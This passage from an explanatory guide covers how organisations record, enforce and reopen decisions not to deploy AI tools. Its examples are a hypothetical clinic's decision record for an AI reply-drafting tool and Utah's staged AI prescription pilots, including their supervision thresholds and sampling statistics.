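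A ban alone leaves staff with the workload that made the tool attractive, and some may turn to unapproved chatbots. The organisation should give them a permitted alternative. For patients' messages, this could be a set of standard, doctor-approved replies that a nurse can send in seconds.

The clinic also has to tell staff what the refusal covers, and tell the vendor not to run a trial with one enthusiastic department. It should tell patients how long a reply normally takes and where to complain if it takes longer. Their complaints are the best sign that the refusal is causing more problems than the clinic expected.

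Finally, the owner sets the conditions for reopening the decision. Many practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey said their organisations were likely to return to abandoned systems. One, whose organisation had withdrawn a chatbot for public-assistance applications, would reconsider it with "better employee bandwidth", and another wanted "more time". These conditions are so vague that anyone who wants the system back can claim to have met them. A specific condition, such as "thirty nurse hours a week on the rota", is much harder to argue about.

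### A sample record

The record below is for the hypothetical clinic with AI-drafted replies, again assuming $6 of benefit per reply and $400 of harm per undetected error. Suppose the clinic has already tested the tool for eight weeks, using planted errors and sending none of the drafts. The names, dates and test results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The clinic will not use version 4 of the drafting tool to answer patients |
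| Owner and date | Dr Helen Marsh, clinical director, 1 December 2026 |
| Reason | Checking every reply takes 50 nurse hours a week, and the clinic has 20. Using the tool for 400 replies would lose about $140 a week. Using it for all 1,000 and checking the riskiest 400 would lose about $1,000 |
| Evidence | Nurses caught 51 of 64 planted errors. The 40% of drafts they marked as riskiest contained only 29 of the 64, and the clinic would need about 39 to break even |
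| Loss to patients | They wait about a day for a reply instead of an hour or two |
| Objection before the decision | A nurse said that patients who write at weekends wait much longer. The clinic will measure weekend waits separately |
| Switch-off | An administrator turned the feature off for all accounts. A nurse logged in and confirmed that it was gone, and will check again after each update |
| Number to report | Drafts the tool produces each month, which should be zero |
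| Permitted alternative | Standard replies that a doctor has approved |
| People told | All staff, the vendor, and patients through a notice on the message page |
| Reopen if | The rota has 30 nurse hours a week for checking; or the riskiest 40% of a new version's drafts contain at least 47 of 64 planted errors; or fewer than 1.3% of a new version's drafts contain an error that matters; or the median wait for a reply exceeds two days for a month |
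| Next review | 1 June 2027, even if nothing has changed |

The staffing condition is set five nurse hours above break-even, where the estimated gain is $140 a week. The condition of 47 out of 64 planted errors also allows for luck. If the drafts the nurses judged riskiest contained only 39 of the errors, the true share they can pick out could easily be below the break-even level of 61%. With 47, the plausible range for that share starts just above 61%.

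A longer wait would be a reason to revisit the decision, because each reply would be worth more. The limited use of 400 replies would pay off once a reply was worth more than about $6.35, so the clinic would have to estimate the new value before deciding.

### Justified returns and erosion

Abandoned systems often come back. Chappidi and Singh left many cases out of their count because the organisation had only suspended the system or had changed and reintroduced it. Their 91 cases therefore cannot show how often an abandonment lasts, but the cases they left out show some of the ways in which it ends:

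- Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operating in Pittsburgh.
- HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest.
- Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

Bringing a system back is justified if the original reason for stopping no longer holds and somebody has checked this first. HireVue's change would resolve an objection to facial analysis, but not doubts about how well the remaining software judges applicants. Moving to another city can resolve an objection about local roads, but it doesn't fix a fault in the vehicle. Malta's new board would matter if the problem had been poor supervision and the board could stop the programme, but much less if people had objected to the surveillance itself.

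Erosion means returning to deployment while the original reason for declining still holds. It can look the same as a justified return in the calculation. Suppose the clinic times its nurses again and finds that a proper check takes 2.5 minutes, not 3. Its 20 hours would then cover 480 replies, and using the tool for those would save about $212 a week instead of losing $140. The clinic should reopen its decision, even though a faster check was not among its conditions for doing so. But if a manager gets the time down to 2.5 minutes by telling nurses to hurry, the calculated gain is the same and the nurses may be missing more errors. The clinic would have to repeat the planted-error test at the new speed to tell which has happened.

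A reopening condition can be wrong, so the owner should be free to change it. The change is safest when made before the next test result arrives, with a written reason and a chance for others to object. If the clinic lowers its requirement from 47 planted errors to 42 just after the nurses' riskiest drafts are found to contain 43, it probably chose the outcome first and then set the requirement to fit.

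### A staged return

An adopter that reopens its decision can start with limited use. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an app from the company Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot will last one year and cover mild to moderate acne, while severe or complex cases go to a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that supervision loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

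The state's own description is stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. Before the company can apply to move to the next stage, the AI must have agreed with physicians in at least 95% of cases and missed no "hard stops", which are rules that block or refer patients such as children and pregnant women. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month. A company that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage.

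#### Evidence for moving forward

The number of patients is a weak reason to relax supervision. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 500 cases, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Either rate may be acceptable for an acne cream, which is all Nolla's app can prescribe, but not for a blood thinner.

Agreement is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the physician or the AI was right. In at least some cases, physicians should record their own decision before they see the AI's, to limit automation bias. The required level of agreement also has to suit the task. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy required more agreement from Legion Health, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions: more than 98% on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A level of 95%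 can be reasonable for an app that makes new acne diagnoses, because two good doctors can reasonably choose different acne creams and the wrong one usually does little harm.

An adopter should set these levels before it starts. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which covers an earlier pilot of AI prescription renewals, listed agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gave no pass mark. The state has since tightened another part of the agreement. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so good results with one group can no longer hide poor results with another.

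Hard stops need a separate test because they may rarely come up. If only five of the first 100 patients should trigger one, an app that recognises 55% of such patients would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all five. Made-up cases can provide more tests without putting anyone at risk.

An organisation should also have evidence of benefit before moving forward. After about three months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the state did not yet have robust evidence that patients were better off, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Checking safety first makes sense as long as somebody eventually measures the benefit, since a safe tool that helps nobody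 still uses physicians' time.

#### Evidence for moving back

Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and such an event returns the pilot to full physician review. This rule is good, but it applies only after someone has been badly hurt. An adopter should also go back a stage if agreement in the regular sample falls below the original pass mark, if the tool misses a hard stop, or if the vendor changes the underlying model. Adopters will mostly have to write such rules themselves. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found little standardisation in the thresholds for acting on a problem or in the actions to take.

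The sample has to be large enough to trigger the rule. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong and a service issues 1,000 a month, a 10% sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. For a service that issues 100 a month, the chance is 18%. Small adopters should therefore set a minimum number of cases to check as well as a percentage.

Returning to full review also requires reviewers. If an organisation gives its reviewers other work once it loosens supervision, it can respond to a problem only by switching the tool off.

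Someone outside the project should be able to force that step. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that they strongly recommended suspending the pilot. It continued because the board could only advise. A working group of the board now at least comments on proposals before the state approves them.

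#### The clinic's route back

The clinic could use the same stages if its vendor releases a more accurate version. Sending all 1,000 replies unchecked would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1.3% contained an error that matters. Because nurses miss a fifth of errors, they would need to check about 290 replies in a row without finding one for the clinic to be reasonably confident that the rate is that low. This would take 14.5 nurse hours, less than the clinic has available in a week.

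The present version, which makes errors in 2% of drafts, would pass such a test less than one time in a hundred, but an acceptable version with a 1% error rate would pass only about one time in ten. A fairer test would cover more replies and allow a few errors, and the clinic has enough nurse time to run one over several weeks. If the new version passed, the nurses could move to checking a fixed number of replies each week. If the error rate rose above 1.3% again, they would go back to checking every reply, up to the number they have time to read.
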